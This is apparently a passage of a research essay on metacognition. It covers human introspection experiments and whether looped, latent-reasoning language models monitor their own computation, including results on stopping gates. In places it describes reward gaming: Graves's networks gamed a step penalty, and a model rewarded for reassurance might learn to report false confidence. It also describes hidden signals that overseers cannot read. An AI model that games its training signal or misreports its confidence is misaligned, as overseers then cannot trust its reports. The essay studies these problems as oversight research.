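People can also be wrong about what caused their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

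They also discuss an older experiment that is closer to latent reasoning. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later reported using the hint. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and the real hint had not.

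Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, not by observing their own thinking. In one study, 152 students read part of a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect as the readers reported, so the readers' explanations contained little that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

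These studies don't show how often people's explanations are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected errors. Many of the participants who denied being influenced may also have been right. In one experiment, memorizing word pairs such as "ocean–moon" raised the share of people who later gave a related answer, such as "Tide" for a detergent, from 10% to 20%. So about half of the people who gave the related answer would have given it anyway, and were right to say that the word pairs had no effect.

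Psychologists who defended verbal reports replied that the reliability of a report depends on what people are asked to report. Explaining a past decision requires a theory of what caused it, whereas thinking aloud during a task only requires people to say what is on their minds. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson's evidence counts mainly against explanations. A confidence rating is more like thinking aloud because it describes a present state, but people can still be wrong about what that state means.

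In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed that people will explain choices they didn't make. Participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces in each of 15 pairs, then were handed the photograph they had chosen and explained their choice. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected face instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87% of these swaps went unnoticed at the time, and 70% remained unnoticed after the experiment. Some people gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in certainty, detail or emotion, so a reader could not have used these features to identify the false ones.

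*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes that researchers have widely replicated the effect, called choice blindness, including with consumer and moral choices. Its interpretation is less settled. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents pupil and behavioural evidence that people detect some swaps without reporting them. In the terms used for AI models, the signal would then be readable but not reported.

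### False insights

Answers that come with a feeling of insight are usually more likely to be correct, but experimenters can also induce that feeling for wrong or irrelevant answers. In 2020 Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues gave people factual claims that each contained a scrambled word. People rated a claim as more likely to be true when unscrambling the word gave them an "Aha!" feeling, although solving the anagram was no evidence for the claim. A follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, extended this finding to broader beliefs about the world.

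*Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* describes two experiments in which researchers led people to expect words on a certain theme, then gave them anagrams that looked like one of those words but had a different solution. People often had an "Aha!" moment with the wrong word. This required both the expectation and the visual similarity. False insights felt weaker than true ones, so the strength of the feeling still gave some information about accuracy.

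### Monitoring with the same evidence or with new evidence

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) explains many of the gaps between confidence and accuracy by treating self-monitoring as judging one's own decision the way one would judge someone else's. Suppose a person must judge whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. The brain receives a noisy sample of evidence, x, which averages +1 if the dots are moving right and −1 if left, with a standard deviation of 1. The person answers "right" if x is above zero and "left" otherwise, and is correct 84% of the time.

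In a *first-order* model, the same sample determines both the answer and the confidence. If the two directions are equally common, the probability that the dots are moving right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

If x is 0.2, the person answers "right" with a confidence of 0.60. If x is 2, the confidence is 0.98. Confidence can never fall below 0.5, because the person would have answered "left" if the sample had favoured "left". It can therefore show that an answer is close to a guess, but never that the answer is probably wrong. When noise produces a sample of 2 although the dots are moving left, the person is 98% sure of the wrong answer.

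In a *second-order* model, the monitor has its own sample and infers how likely the decision is to be correct. Suppose the deciding sample is again 0.2, so the answer is "right". The monitor receives this answer but not the sample behind it. Its own sample, with independent noise, is −1.0, which favours "left" by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The answer itself favours "right" by a factor of 5.3, because the person says "right" on 84% of rightward trials and 16% of leftward ones. The odds that the answer is correct are therefore 5.3 to 7.4, a probability of 0.42, so the monitor detects a likely error.

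In 1,000 such decisions, this monitor would identify about 90 of the 159 errors and wrongly flag about 28 of the 841 correct answers. It would do better if it also had access to the deciding sample. In the example, that sample's evidence for "right" was only 0.2, so including it would lower the monitor's confidence to 0.17. Fleming and Daw call this version a *postdecisional* model because it describes people who keep their original evidence and receive more after deciding.

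The second-order model can reproduce several patterns found in experiments. Adding noise to the monitor's sample lowers meta-d′ without changing accuracy, as in the patients with prefrontal damage. Giving the monitor a very precise sample can raise meta-d′ above d′. In the extreme case, called "blind insight", people answer at or near chance but can still tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

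The model also predicts that making a decision helps people judge it, because the decision gives the monitor information about a process it can't observe directly. In an anagram experiment that Fleming and Daw cite, people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when they gave it after deciding than before. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* (2015), Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues found further support by applying magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Stimulating the area for the response that people had not chosen lowered their confidence in correct answers but did not affect their visual accuracy. Neither finding shows that all confidence works this way, and Fleming and Daw don't claim that it does.

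### What a monitor gains and loses by being separate

First-order confidence can't fall below 50% in a reasoner that chooses the more probable of two options. The same limit applies to a monitor that receives only a blurred copy of the evidence used to choose. Every sample of evidence that could have led to the choice makes it at least 50% likely to be right, and the monitor's confidence is an average over those samples. Putting the monitor in a different part of the brain or network therefore doesn't remove the limit unless the monitor also receives different information.

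In Fleming and Daw's model, even a precise monitor detects fewer errors as its sample of the evidence becomes more closely correlated with the sample used to decide, and it detects none when the two are identical. This prediction is open to dispute. An earlier model of confidence in memory, which compares the monitor's sample with fixed thresholds, predicts that a closer correlation would improve self-monitoring by tying confidence more closely to the evidence behind the decision.

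A separate monitor has a different weakness, because it relies on an estimate of decision accuracy that can become outdated. In the example, that estimate is 84%. If accuracy fell to 60% and the estimate didn't change, the monitor's confidence would still be 0.42 when the true probability was 0.17. Fleming and Daw simulated mistaken estimates of this kind and produced both overconfidence and underconfidence.

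The same trade-off would apply to a latent-reasoning model. If it calculates its confidence from the same hidden states as its answer, a false assumption that shapes the answer can also make the model confident in it. Checking the answer by another method would provide some new information, but only about the steps the two methods don't share. Someone who checks a restaurant bill by adding the prices in a different order may catch a slip in the addition, but if they misread a price when copying it down, they will get the same wrong total.

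## Would training give a latent-reasoning model a reason to monitor itself?

Training should reward self-monitoring in a model that chooses how long to think, provided that extra thinking is penalized and the question alone doesn't show how much is needed. Training gives the model much less reason to make the results of that monitoring understandable to people. A model that does the same amount of computation on every problem may have no reason to monitor itself.

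### What another loop is worth

Someone checking a restaurant bill has to decide when to stop. In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general rule for such decisions, based on what they called the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines this value as the expected improvement in a decision from doing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computation involved. Under the rule, a system should keep thinking while some computation has a positive value, and otherwise act.

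For a looped model with time for only one more loop, the rule is simple:

value of the loop = (expected chance of success after it) − (chance of success now) − (cost of the loop)

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and each loop carries a penalty of 0.01. If another loop would raise the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.65, its net value is 0.04 and the model should continue. If it would raise the chance from 0.950 to 0.952, its net value is −0.008 and the model should stop.

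Nobody gives the model these probabilities, so it has to estimate the gain, and a good estimate would be a metacognitive signal. But the gain is not the same as confidence. The model should also stop when it will probably fail either way, such as when another loop would raise its chance of success only from 0.100 to 0.101. So, as with people, stopping doesn't show that the model is sure of its answer.

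When there is time for several loops, deciding whether to continue by looking only one loop ahead can be a mistake. Suppose one loop would raise the chance of success from 0.60 to only 0.605, but a second would raise it to 0.70. The first loop's gain is too small to justify its penalty, but the two loops together gain 0.10 for a total penalty of 0.02. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved that whenever this one-step rule favours continuing, the best policy does too. So when the two disagree about stopping, the one-step rule stops too early.

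They also proved that the best policy does, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. If the model's chance of success is 0.60, perfect information would raise it to 1, and each loop carries a penalty of 0.01, the model should use at most 0.40 / 0.01 = 40 more loops on average. If its chance of success is already 0.95, the limit is 5 loops.

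To decide whether to abstain, a model needs to estimate its chance of being right rather than the expected gain. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and "I don't know" scores zero, a model that has finished thinking should answer only if that chance is above 0.5. If wrong answers lose no points, the model should always guess, so this decision gives it no reason to estimate its confidence. To decide whether to backtrack, the model needs to compare its chance of success on the current path with its chance after starting again, allowing for the extra work.

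*MetaCtrl* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that write out their thoughts. It describes overthinking as continuing to compute after it has stopped being worthwhile, and underthinking as stopping while it still is.

### Can training teach a network when to think?

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes a small network that learned for itself when to think. It was trained to reach a goal in a maze as often as possible within 20 seconds. At each step it could either move, which took 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route of up to eight moves, which took 120 milliseconds. The trained network imagined a route on about 30% of its steps, and did so more often when it was far from the goal and early in a trial. So did the 94 people who played the same game, judging by how long they thought.

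This shows that training can produce useful control, but the network may not have been monitoring its own computation. Its input included the maze, so distance from the goal might have been enough to determine when to plan. The researchers had also trained it to predict the reward it would get from each position, so it didn't have to learn that estimate from the task reward alone.

Fixed habits can work well because estimating the value of every computation also takes computation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian note that this estimate is often harder to make than the original decision. They recommend seeking the program that performs best overall on the available hardware, rather than one that makes the ideal choice at every step. For a looped model, the best program might always use eight loops for long multiplication and two for a greeting.

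Such a habit fails when two problems look alike but the model reasons well on one and badly on the other. Training therefore gives the model the strongest incentive to monitor itself when mistakes are hard to predict from the question and the model has time to correct them.

Language models that reason in text can reason well and still control their effort poorly. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The models could see how many points each question was worth and had one token budget for the whole exam. They mostly worked through the questions in the order given (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and the points made almost no difference to how much effort they spent on each question. The correlation between points and effort was highest on the longest exams, where it was only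 0.11.

Harder questions received more tokens, but this effect weakened from 0.33 with five questions to 0.11 with twenty. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that models keep working once they have started a hard question, without deciding in advance to give it more effort. Telling the models to plan their budget made them spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the more valuable questions.

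*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, also concludes that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring better metacognition. It cites evidence that DeepSeek-R1, a text-reasoning model, can't judge the length of its own reasoning. These results don't refute the incentive argument, because the models may never have had to divide a budget between questions during training. But they show that developers can't assume a model has learned to value its computation just because it reasons well.

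### Why the signals might stay private

Even if a model monitors itself, overseers may not be able to understand the result. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, distinguish implicit metacognition, which works automatically and controls a person's own processing, from explicit metacognition, which is conscious and which people can put into words.

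For example, a group of neurons in the visual cortex might represent the length of a line by their average firing rate. How much their firing rates differ then indicates how reliable that estimate is. If the brain gives the estimate less weight when the rates differ more, Shea and colleagues count this as implicit metacognition, even if the person never feels unsure. They also describe a patient who adjusted to the difficulty of a task without consciously feeling any effort.

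Both forms occur in typing. *Knowing Ourselves Together* (Heyes, Bang and colleagues, 2020) describes research in which skilled typists were slightly slower on the keystroke after an error. Typists can also report their errors, but different factors affect the slowing and the reports, so experimenters can change one without the other.

Shea and colleagues argue that people need the explicit form to work together. Within one brain, learning can connect a sign of unreliability directly to the behaviour it should change. It can't do this between two brains, so people have to put the information into a form they can share. Someone hunting a rabbit with a friend can say how sure they are that they saw it, and the friend can decide how much to rely on that. In experiments on joint visual decisions, people did better when they could tell each other how confident they were.

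Heyes and colleagues go further and argue that people learn explicit metacognition from one another. A child has to learn to tell uncertainty apart from other feelings, such as fear, and what it means. Adults can relearn what such feelings mean. When experimenters showed people true statements that were hard to process and false ones that were easy, the participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.

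People must also agree on how to express their confidence. If "sure" means an 85% chance to one person and 75% to another, they will misjudge each other. Heyes and colleagues report that people from the same culture generally agree on which expressions imply more confidence, but not on the exact probabilities. Groups making joint decisions in the laboratory quickly develop a common way of expressing confidence, and those that coordinate better are more accurate.

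If these accounts are right, rewarding a model only for solving problems would favour signals the model uses over signals it reports. Training could connect a pattern in the hidden states directly to a stopping gate, and the model would never need to describe the pattern. Human text gives a language model many ways of saying "I'm fairly sure", but those words describe the writers' confidence, and nothing in the text pairs them with the model's own hidden states.

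The accounts also suggest how reported signals could arise. Models rewarded for joint decisions would benefit from reporting to each other how reliable their answers are, and developers can reward truthful statements of confidence directly. But *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) notes that although explicit metacognition lets people justify their behaviour to others, their reports can be very inaccurate. A model rewarded for reassuring its partners might likewise learn to report high confidence without learning to tell when its answers are right.

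### Animals, infants and other objections

Animal behavior challenges the idea that elaborate self-monitoring depends on culture. Shea and colleagues review evidence that animals are more likely to look for information, or to skip a decision, in situations where people would feel unsure. *Mirror-induced origination process of human self-consciousness* describes an experiment in which researchers hid bait in one of four tubes. Chimpanzees, orangutans and children preferred to look inside before choosing if they hadn't seen where the bait went.

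Some animal results suggest a separate monitoring process. In rodents and monkeys, temporarily shutting down part of the prefrontal cortex can change how well behaviour tracks accuracy without changing accuracy. Heyes and colleagues accept that this may be second-order monitoring, but argue that animals could learn it automatically through reward. On their view, an internal sign of confidence might trigger a bet without the animal understanding what the sign means.

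Shea and colleagues propose a test for explicit metacognition. After an animal has learned to bet on decisions it is likely to get right, researchers would reverse the rule and reward it only for betting on decisions it is likely to get wrong. An animal with explicit metacognition should be able to learn the new rule.

Both sides of this dispute accept that animals can use signals about their own processing without language or teaching, and this agreement matters more for AI models than the dispute does. It supports the claim that a system can use such signals without reporting them to anyone, though evolution shaped animal brains long before any experimenter rewarded the animals.

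Infants raise a different problem because they seem to communicate uncertainty very early. In 2016 Louise Goupil and colleagues reported that infants ask for help when they don't know something. Heyes and colleagues accept that infants may inherit a basic capacity for implicit metacognition, but argue that the explicit form develops slowly through learning. They also cite evidence that three-year-olds who are given pictures to point to can show which of their visual judgments are more likely to be right. The children may already have had this ability and needed only a way to express it, or the pictures may have helped teach it. Infants have also spent a lot of time with other people, so an early start doesn't rule out social learning.

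Much of the best evidence for the cultural account comes from teaching. In one experiment, feedback on people's confidence in a visual task also improved the calibration of their confidence in a memory task. This shows that teaching can improve explicit metacognition, but not that teaching creates it.

Heyes and colleagues knew of no studies of whether people from different cultures differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones; existing studies had compared only how confident people were. Twin studies had found a genetic contribution to people's general level of confidence, but none had examined how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Shea and colleagues also call the evidence for their own hypothesis limited.

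People also use explicit metacognition when they are alone, for instance to decide what to study. Shea and colleagues suggest that this began as a side effect of cooperation. But Heyes and colleagues note that explicit signals also let different processes within one person share information. That could be useful even if the person never communicates the signals to anyone else. A large network might similarly benefit from a common format that many of its parts can use. Such a format could be easier for a probe to find, although it wouldn't have to resemble language.

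### Can a model inspect reasoning it hasn't written down?

Written reasoning may help the model as well as its overseers. A reader argued this in a comment on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The post uses "neuralese" to mean long chains of latent reasoning that people can't read.

The commenter argued that a model with a legible chain of thought can review it to find what caused a mistake, or how it could have reached the right answer faster. The model could then insert a remark such as "Ah I made a mistake" and continue, and developers could train it on the edited reasoning if the result improved. The commenter called it "unclear or dubious" that a model could do this with neuralese, but expected some details of the proposal to be wrong.

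The post's author agreed that this was a good point but expected latent-reasoning models to develop their own ways of reflecting eventually. The author took Anthropic's research on introspection in language models as a sign that training already encourages this, but acknowledged that deep reflection on hidden states might be much harder than reflection on text.

The two positions are compatible, because noticing a problem is easier than finding its cause. A general sign that the reasoning is going badly is enough to justify another loop. The commenter's method requires the model to locate a particular mistake, which is easier when the steps are written out in order. But a model that inspects its own chain of thought will miss any mistake it made in hidden states and never wrote down.

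A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban shows that latent reasoning can at least recover from a bad plan. The player pushes boxes onto targets, and some pushes can't be undone. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used probes to read where the network planned to push the boxes, up to 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy. They could change a box's direction as intended about half the time by editing the network's hidden states. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

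This doesn't show that the network noticed the plan was poor. The network refines its plan with each round of computation, and that process might improve any plan without separately detecting errors.

### When there is no decision to make

Some latent-reasoning models, such as Huginn, do not control how many loops they run, either in training or in use. The loops use the same amount of compute whatever the model does, so estimating whether another loop is worthwhile has no benefit. This suggests that a model trained at a fixed depth may never learn to make that estimate.

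But such a model may have other decisions to make, such as whether to write more text, try a different approach or admit that it doesn't know. Pretraining also rewards it for giving suitable probabilities to possible next tokens, so it must represent some uncertainty. That uncertainty may not be about its reasoning, since a model can be unsure which word comes next simply because several would fit.

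A network may also find its own way to get more time. The Sokoban network does a fixed amount of computation per move, applying three layers three times. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it learned to "pace", moving in a circle before making pushes it couldn't undo. It lost 0.1 points for each move but earned 10 for finishing a level. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

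To check that the pacing was useful for the extra time and not the movement, the researchers trained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still. It replaced some of the pacing with waiting, but spent the same total number of steps on the two. So fixing the amount of computation per step removes the incentive to control thinking time only if the model can't take more steps.

Pacing still doesn't prove that the network monitored its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each plan was and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare plans. It may instead have learned to delay in certain layouts.

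A fixed-depth model with no reason to monitor itself could still have a readable signal that it doesn't use, such as a trace of conflict between two possible answers.

### What each view predicts

Researchers could compare looped models with the same size and training data, some with a fixed number of loops and others that choose when to stop and are penalized for each loop. They could also corrupt an intermediate result without changing the question, for example by changing a carried digit during a long addition. If the model then ran a different number of loops, its decision to stop could not be based only on the question.

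| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing when to stop rewards self-monitoring | Hidden states predict the gain from another loop better than the question text does, and the model loops for longer after fixable damage | The number of loops depends only on the question |
| Fixed habits are enough | The model stops at its usual point even when more loops would repair the damage | The model continues until it has repaired the damage |
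| Task reward produces private signals | Changing the signal changes when the model stops, but not how confident it says it is | Without training in reporting, the model's stated confidence follows the signal |
| A fixed-depth model has no reason to monitor itself | Models that choose when to stop depend more on such signals than fixed-depth models do | Fixed-depth models use equally accurate signals to backtrack or abstain |
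| Written reasoning makes self-inspection easier | A latent-reasoning model locates fewer of its own mistakes than an equally accurate model that reasons in text | The two locate mistakes equally well |

The damage has to resemble mistakes the model really makes. Random noise could push the hidden states into patterns that never occurred in training, and the model might then keep looping because its stopping gate failed, not because it detected an error. Researchers also need to match accuracy, as in studies of people.

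Testing whether signals stay private is harder in a language model, because it may output "I'm not sure" for questions that people usually find hard, and so appear to report a signal it isn't using. Researchers therefore need to keep the question the same when they change the signal.

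## What do models that learn when to stop thinking show?

A stopping gate is the clearest example of a self-monitoring signal created by training. Experiments with gates show that a looped model's hidden states contain information about whether more thinking will help. But trained gates often use this information no better than simple rules do, such as stopping when the model is confident or its answer stops changing. A decision to stop also doesn't mean that the answer is right.

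### The first stopping gates

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) added a "halting unit" to networks that can process the same input repeatedly. After each step the unit produced a number between 0 and 1, and the network stopped when the sum of these numbers reached 0.99. Without a limit, such a network tends to take as many steps as possible, so Graves penalized each step during training.

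One task was to determine whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Networks that could take only one step were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks with the halting unit and a small enough penalty had an average error below 5%. The results depended heavily on the size of the penalty, which Graves had to choose by hand.

Graves also tried penalizing the *expected* number of steps, calculated from the halting unit's outputs. The networks learned to assign nearly all the probability of stopping to the first step, but not quite enough to trigger a stop, so they kept going. They also made their last hidden states very large, so that these dominated the answer despite their small weight. The halting unit's output no longer reflected how long the network computed, because training rewarded a low expected number of steps whether or not it was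 accurate.

Five years later, in *PonderNet*, Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) replaced the penalty with training that pulled the network towards a preset stopping pattern, which favoured early steps but gave every step some chance. They trained the network on lists with up to 48 non-zero numbers and tested it on lists with 49 to 96. It was almost always right, while Graves's method did no better than chance. It also took about five steps on the test lists, up from about three. It may have taken more steps because the lists contained more non-zero numbers, rather than because it detected that its calculation was unfinished.

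### How a gate decides when to stop

Ouro and several other looped models use gates based on PonderNet. After loop t, the gate calculates

λₜ = σ(w·hₜ + b)

This is the same formula as for a simple probe, applied to the hidden state hₜ. Here λₜ is the chance of stopping now if the model has not stopped already. The chance of stopping at exactly loop t is therefore

pₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

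The last loop gets whatever probability remains. Suppose a model has four loops and the gate's first three outputs are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8:

| Loop | Chance of stopping if still running | Chance of stopping at this loop | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 4 | – | 0.09 (the remainder) | 1.00 |

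The model stops at the first loop where the running total reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 stops it at loop three, and a threshold of 0.5 at loop two. Users can change the threshold without retraining the model.

The average of this distribution is 2.44 loops, but the threshold rule can stop far from the average. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained a model with up to eight loops whose gate predicted an average of 3.74. With a threshold of 0.9, the model ran an average of 7.76 loops. An overseer who relied on the gate's prediction would have underestimated the model's computation by about half.

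During training, the same distribution determines how much each loop counts towards the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces:

loss = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + p₄ℓ₄

Here ℓₜ is the error of the prediction after loop t. If the four errors are 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.91. Training can lower this loss by improving the predictions or by moving probability towards the loops that predict best. The gate therefore also sets how much the model learns from each loop. In the example, loop two counts five times as much as loop four.

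### How Ouro's gate was trained

In the first stage, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro and its gate together using this kind of loss. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate gives them more probability, they get more training, and they improve further, until all the probability can end up on the last loop. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added a term that rewarded the gate for spreading its probability across loops.

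In the second stage, they froze the rest of the model and trained only the gate. For each token, they measured how much the latest loop had reduced the prediction error, and converted this improvement, I, into a target probability of continuing:

target = σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

An improvement of 0.05 sets the target probability of continuing at 0.90. If a loop leaves the prediction unchanged or makes it worse, the target is 0.44, the lowest it can be. The gate therefore never learns to give a high probability of stopping at any one loop, even when further loops would make the prediction worse.

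When the model is in use, the correct next token isn't available, so the gate can't calculate the improvement. It has to estimate from the hidden state whether the loop helped, which makes its output a metacognitive signal. But the gate's decision is based on the last loop's gain, so it can stop too early, as can a rule that considers only the next loop.

Zhu and colleagues tested the smaller Ouro model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. With an average of 2.5 loops, the model scored about 66% after both stages of gate training and about 64% after only the first. When it always ran all four loops, it scored about 67%. An untrained rule, which stopped when the hidden state changed little between loops, came within one or two points of the fully trained gate.

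More loops can also lower accuracy. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the reasoning version of the larger Ouro model solved 52% of the problems with two loops, 70% with three and 65% with four. With eight loops, twice as many as in training, it solved 39%.

### Trained gates against simple rules

In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) tested whether a model needs a trained gate. They trained small looped models, with four layers and up to six loops, to solve arithmetic problems with up to ten operations. The arithmetic was modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22. The models had to give the answer without writing any steps.

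In some models, Popescu and colleagues trained a gate together with the rest of the network. The others had no gate, and each loop's share of the loss was fixed in advance. One version weighted all six loops equally, while another gave the first loop 30%, the second 21%, and so on, with the remainder going to the last.

Popescu and colleagues added a stopping rule after training to the models without gates. *Confidence* rules stop when the model strongly favours one answer, as measured by the probability of the top answer, its margin over the second, or the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. *Convergence* rules stop when another loop barely changes the answer probabilities or the hidden state. The researchers chose the thresholds on one set of problems and tested them on another.

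The table shows the average number of loops each model needed to reach a given accuracy:

| Weight on the loops in training | Stopping rule | 95% correct | 98% correct | 99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, more on early loops | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Set by a gate, pulled towards early loops | Simple gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Set by a gate, pulled towards early loops | Two-layer gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |
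| Fixed, equal | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| Set by a gate, pulled towards equal | Simple gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
| Set by a gate, pulled towards equal | Two-layer gate | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |

The models without gates did better even though the comparison favoured the gates. Popescu and colleagues used the best training setting they had found for each type of gate, but for the models without gates they used the same confidence rule throughout.

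On an easier task, determining whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, nearly all the models got about 99% right. They differed mainly in how many loops they used. With equal weights, a confidence rule averaged 1.30 loops and the simple gate averaged 1.77.

### Why the trained gates did worse

The gates gave harder problems a higher probability of stopping late. But stopping later helps only if the later loops produce better answers. In one model with a gate, accuracy was 75.4% when the gate controlled when to stop, after an average of 1.59 loops, and 76.1% when the model always ran all six. The gate's stopping points were reasonable, since running more loops would have improved accuracy very little.

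To test the gate separately from the computation, Popescu and colleagues froze trained models and fitted new gates to them. On models trained with fixed weights, the new gates reached nearly the accuracy of the last loop in far fewer loops, but on models trained with a gate, they did no better than the old gates. So even a simple gate can learn a good stopping rule if the hidden states are suitable. Poor stopping seems to come mainly from training the gate and the model together, which lets the gate's early estimates of where to stop determine which loops are trained.

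Other studies support this diagnosis. Wu and colleagues found that a loss weighted by the gate's own probabilities worked only with a strong pull towards early stopping. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that gates trained on binary addition with PonderNet's method often learned to stop at nearly the same loop every time. A gate trained by reinforcement learning was more stable and did better on additions unlike those it was trained on. The problem may therefore come from one common way of training gates rather than from gates in general.

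### The results on Ouro

Popescu and colleagues also tested the released Ouro models, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They couldn't change how Ouro had been trained, so they compared its gate with other rules applied to the same hidden states.

The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in 5 of the 12 comparisons and used fewer loops in 7. It did both in 3. For example, on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the smaller model scored 72.9% with 3.13 loops under a simple rule and 72.8% with 3.94 loops under the gate. But the gate was more accurate with fewer loops in 2 comparisons, and equally accurate with fewer loops in another.

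This is close to a draw, and much weaker evidence against gates than the arithmetic results. Many of the differences were small, each came from a single run, and the best simple rule varied from test to test. Using one simple rule for every test would probably give worse results than these figures. Ouro's gate had also been trained in a second stage with the rest of the model frozen, which may have undone some of the harm from joint training.

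### When a trained rule wins

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) examined how the choice of threshold affects such comparisons. Pagadala used the smaller Ouro model and kept the test set sealed until the analysis plan was final. The main comparison covered 4,750 questions from three benchmarks.

Pagadala trained a probe to predict whether Ouro's current answer would stay the same through the remaining loops. The probe's inputs included the model's confidence, the length of the text and the output of Ouro's gate. The probe and the gate each made one decision per question.

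Both methods were limited to thresholds that lost no more than one percentage point of accuracy on practice data. A stricter version of this rule also required a statistical upper estimate of the loss to be within one point. The probe saved more loops than the gate under the stricter rule (23.9% versus 18.6%), but the gate saved more under the looser one (35.9% versus 33.7%).

The looser rule's result deserves less weight because five of its six chosen settings lost more than one point of accuracy on the test questions. The stricter rule's comparison isn't perfectly fair either, because the probe saved more loops partly by losing more accuracy, an average of 0.39 points compared with 0.08 for the gate.

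The most informative comparison was between the probe and a rule that needed no trained classifier. The rule stopped the model when the probabilities of the possible answers changed little from one loop to the next, and it saved 23.8% of the loops, almost exactly as many as the probe. Pagadala concluded that the study did not show that training the probe helped, but also did not show that the two methods were equivalent.

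This is consistent with Popescu and colleagues' finding that a simple rule can match a trained one. But the studies differ on which simple rules work. In the arithmetic models, confidence rules worked best. In Pagadala's test, they saved 17.0% to 17.9% of the loops, slightly less than Ouro's gate. Rules based on changes in the hidden state, which had often done well for Popescu and colleagues on Ouro, also saved less than the gate. The two studies chose their thresholds differently, and Popescu and colleagues didn't explain how they selected the settings they reported for Ouro. So neither study supports a general ranking of trained gates, confidence rules and convergence rules.

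### Signals without a dedicated monitor

The arithmetic models without gates had no way to stop early during training and no reward for doing so. Yet the spread of their answer probabilities, measured as entropy, tracked the difficulty of the problem almost perfectly. At nearly every loop, average entropy was higher for problems with more operations, and this held even for problems with more operations than any in training. The input didn't state the number of operations, but the model could have worked it out from the problem.

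These signals were a by-product of training every loop to predict the answer. The researchers' stopping rule used them, but the models themselves did not. This is encouraging for overseers, because a model can contain useful information that its developers never tried to create. The result also shows that a good stopping signal is not evidence of a separate monitoring process.

Pagadala points out that even Ouro's released code runs every loop, and that the gate only selects which loop's output to use. *Looped Transformers*, a survey of the field by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), makes the same point. Users therefore have to change the code before the gate can save any computation.

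Difficulty is also harder to see in ordinary language than in the arithmetic task. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) studied eight looped models working on written mathematics problems. The most likely token changed about as often during the loops on the hardest problems as on the easiest, possibly because the models could write out their working, so a hard problem took more tokens but not necessarily harder ones.

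In most of the models, between 76% and 89% of the tokens in the answer were already final after the first loop. In tests that allowed six loops, Ouro's gate stopped 3.2 to 4.1 loops after that point. The extra loops can still make a token more probable after it has become the top choice, and the gate's training counted that as an improvement.

### Stopping is not the same as being right

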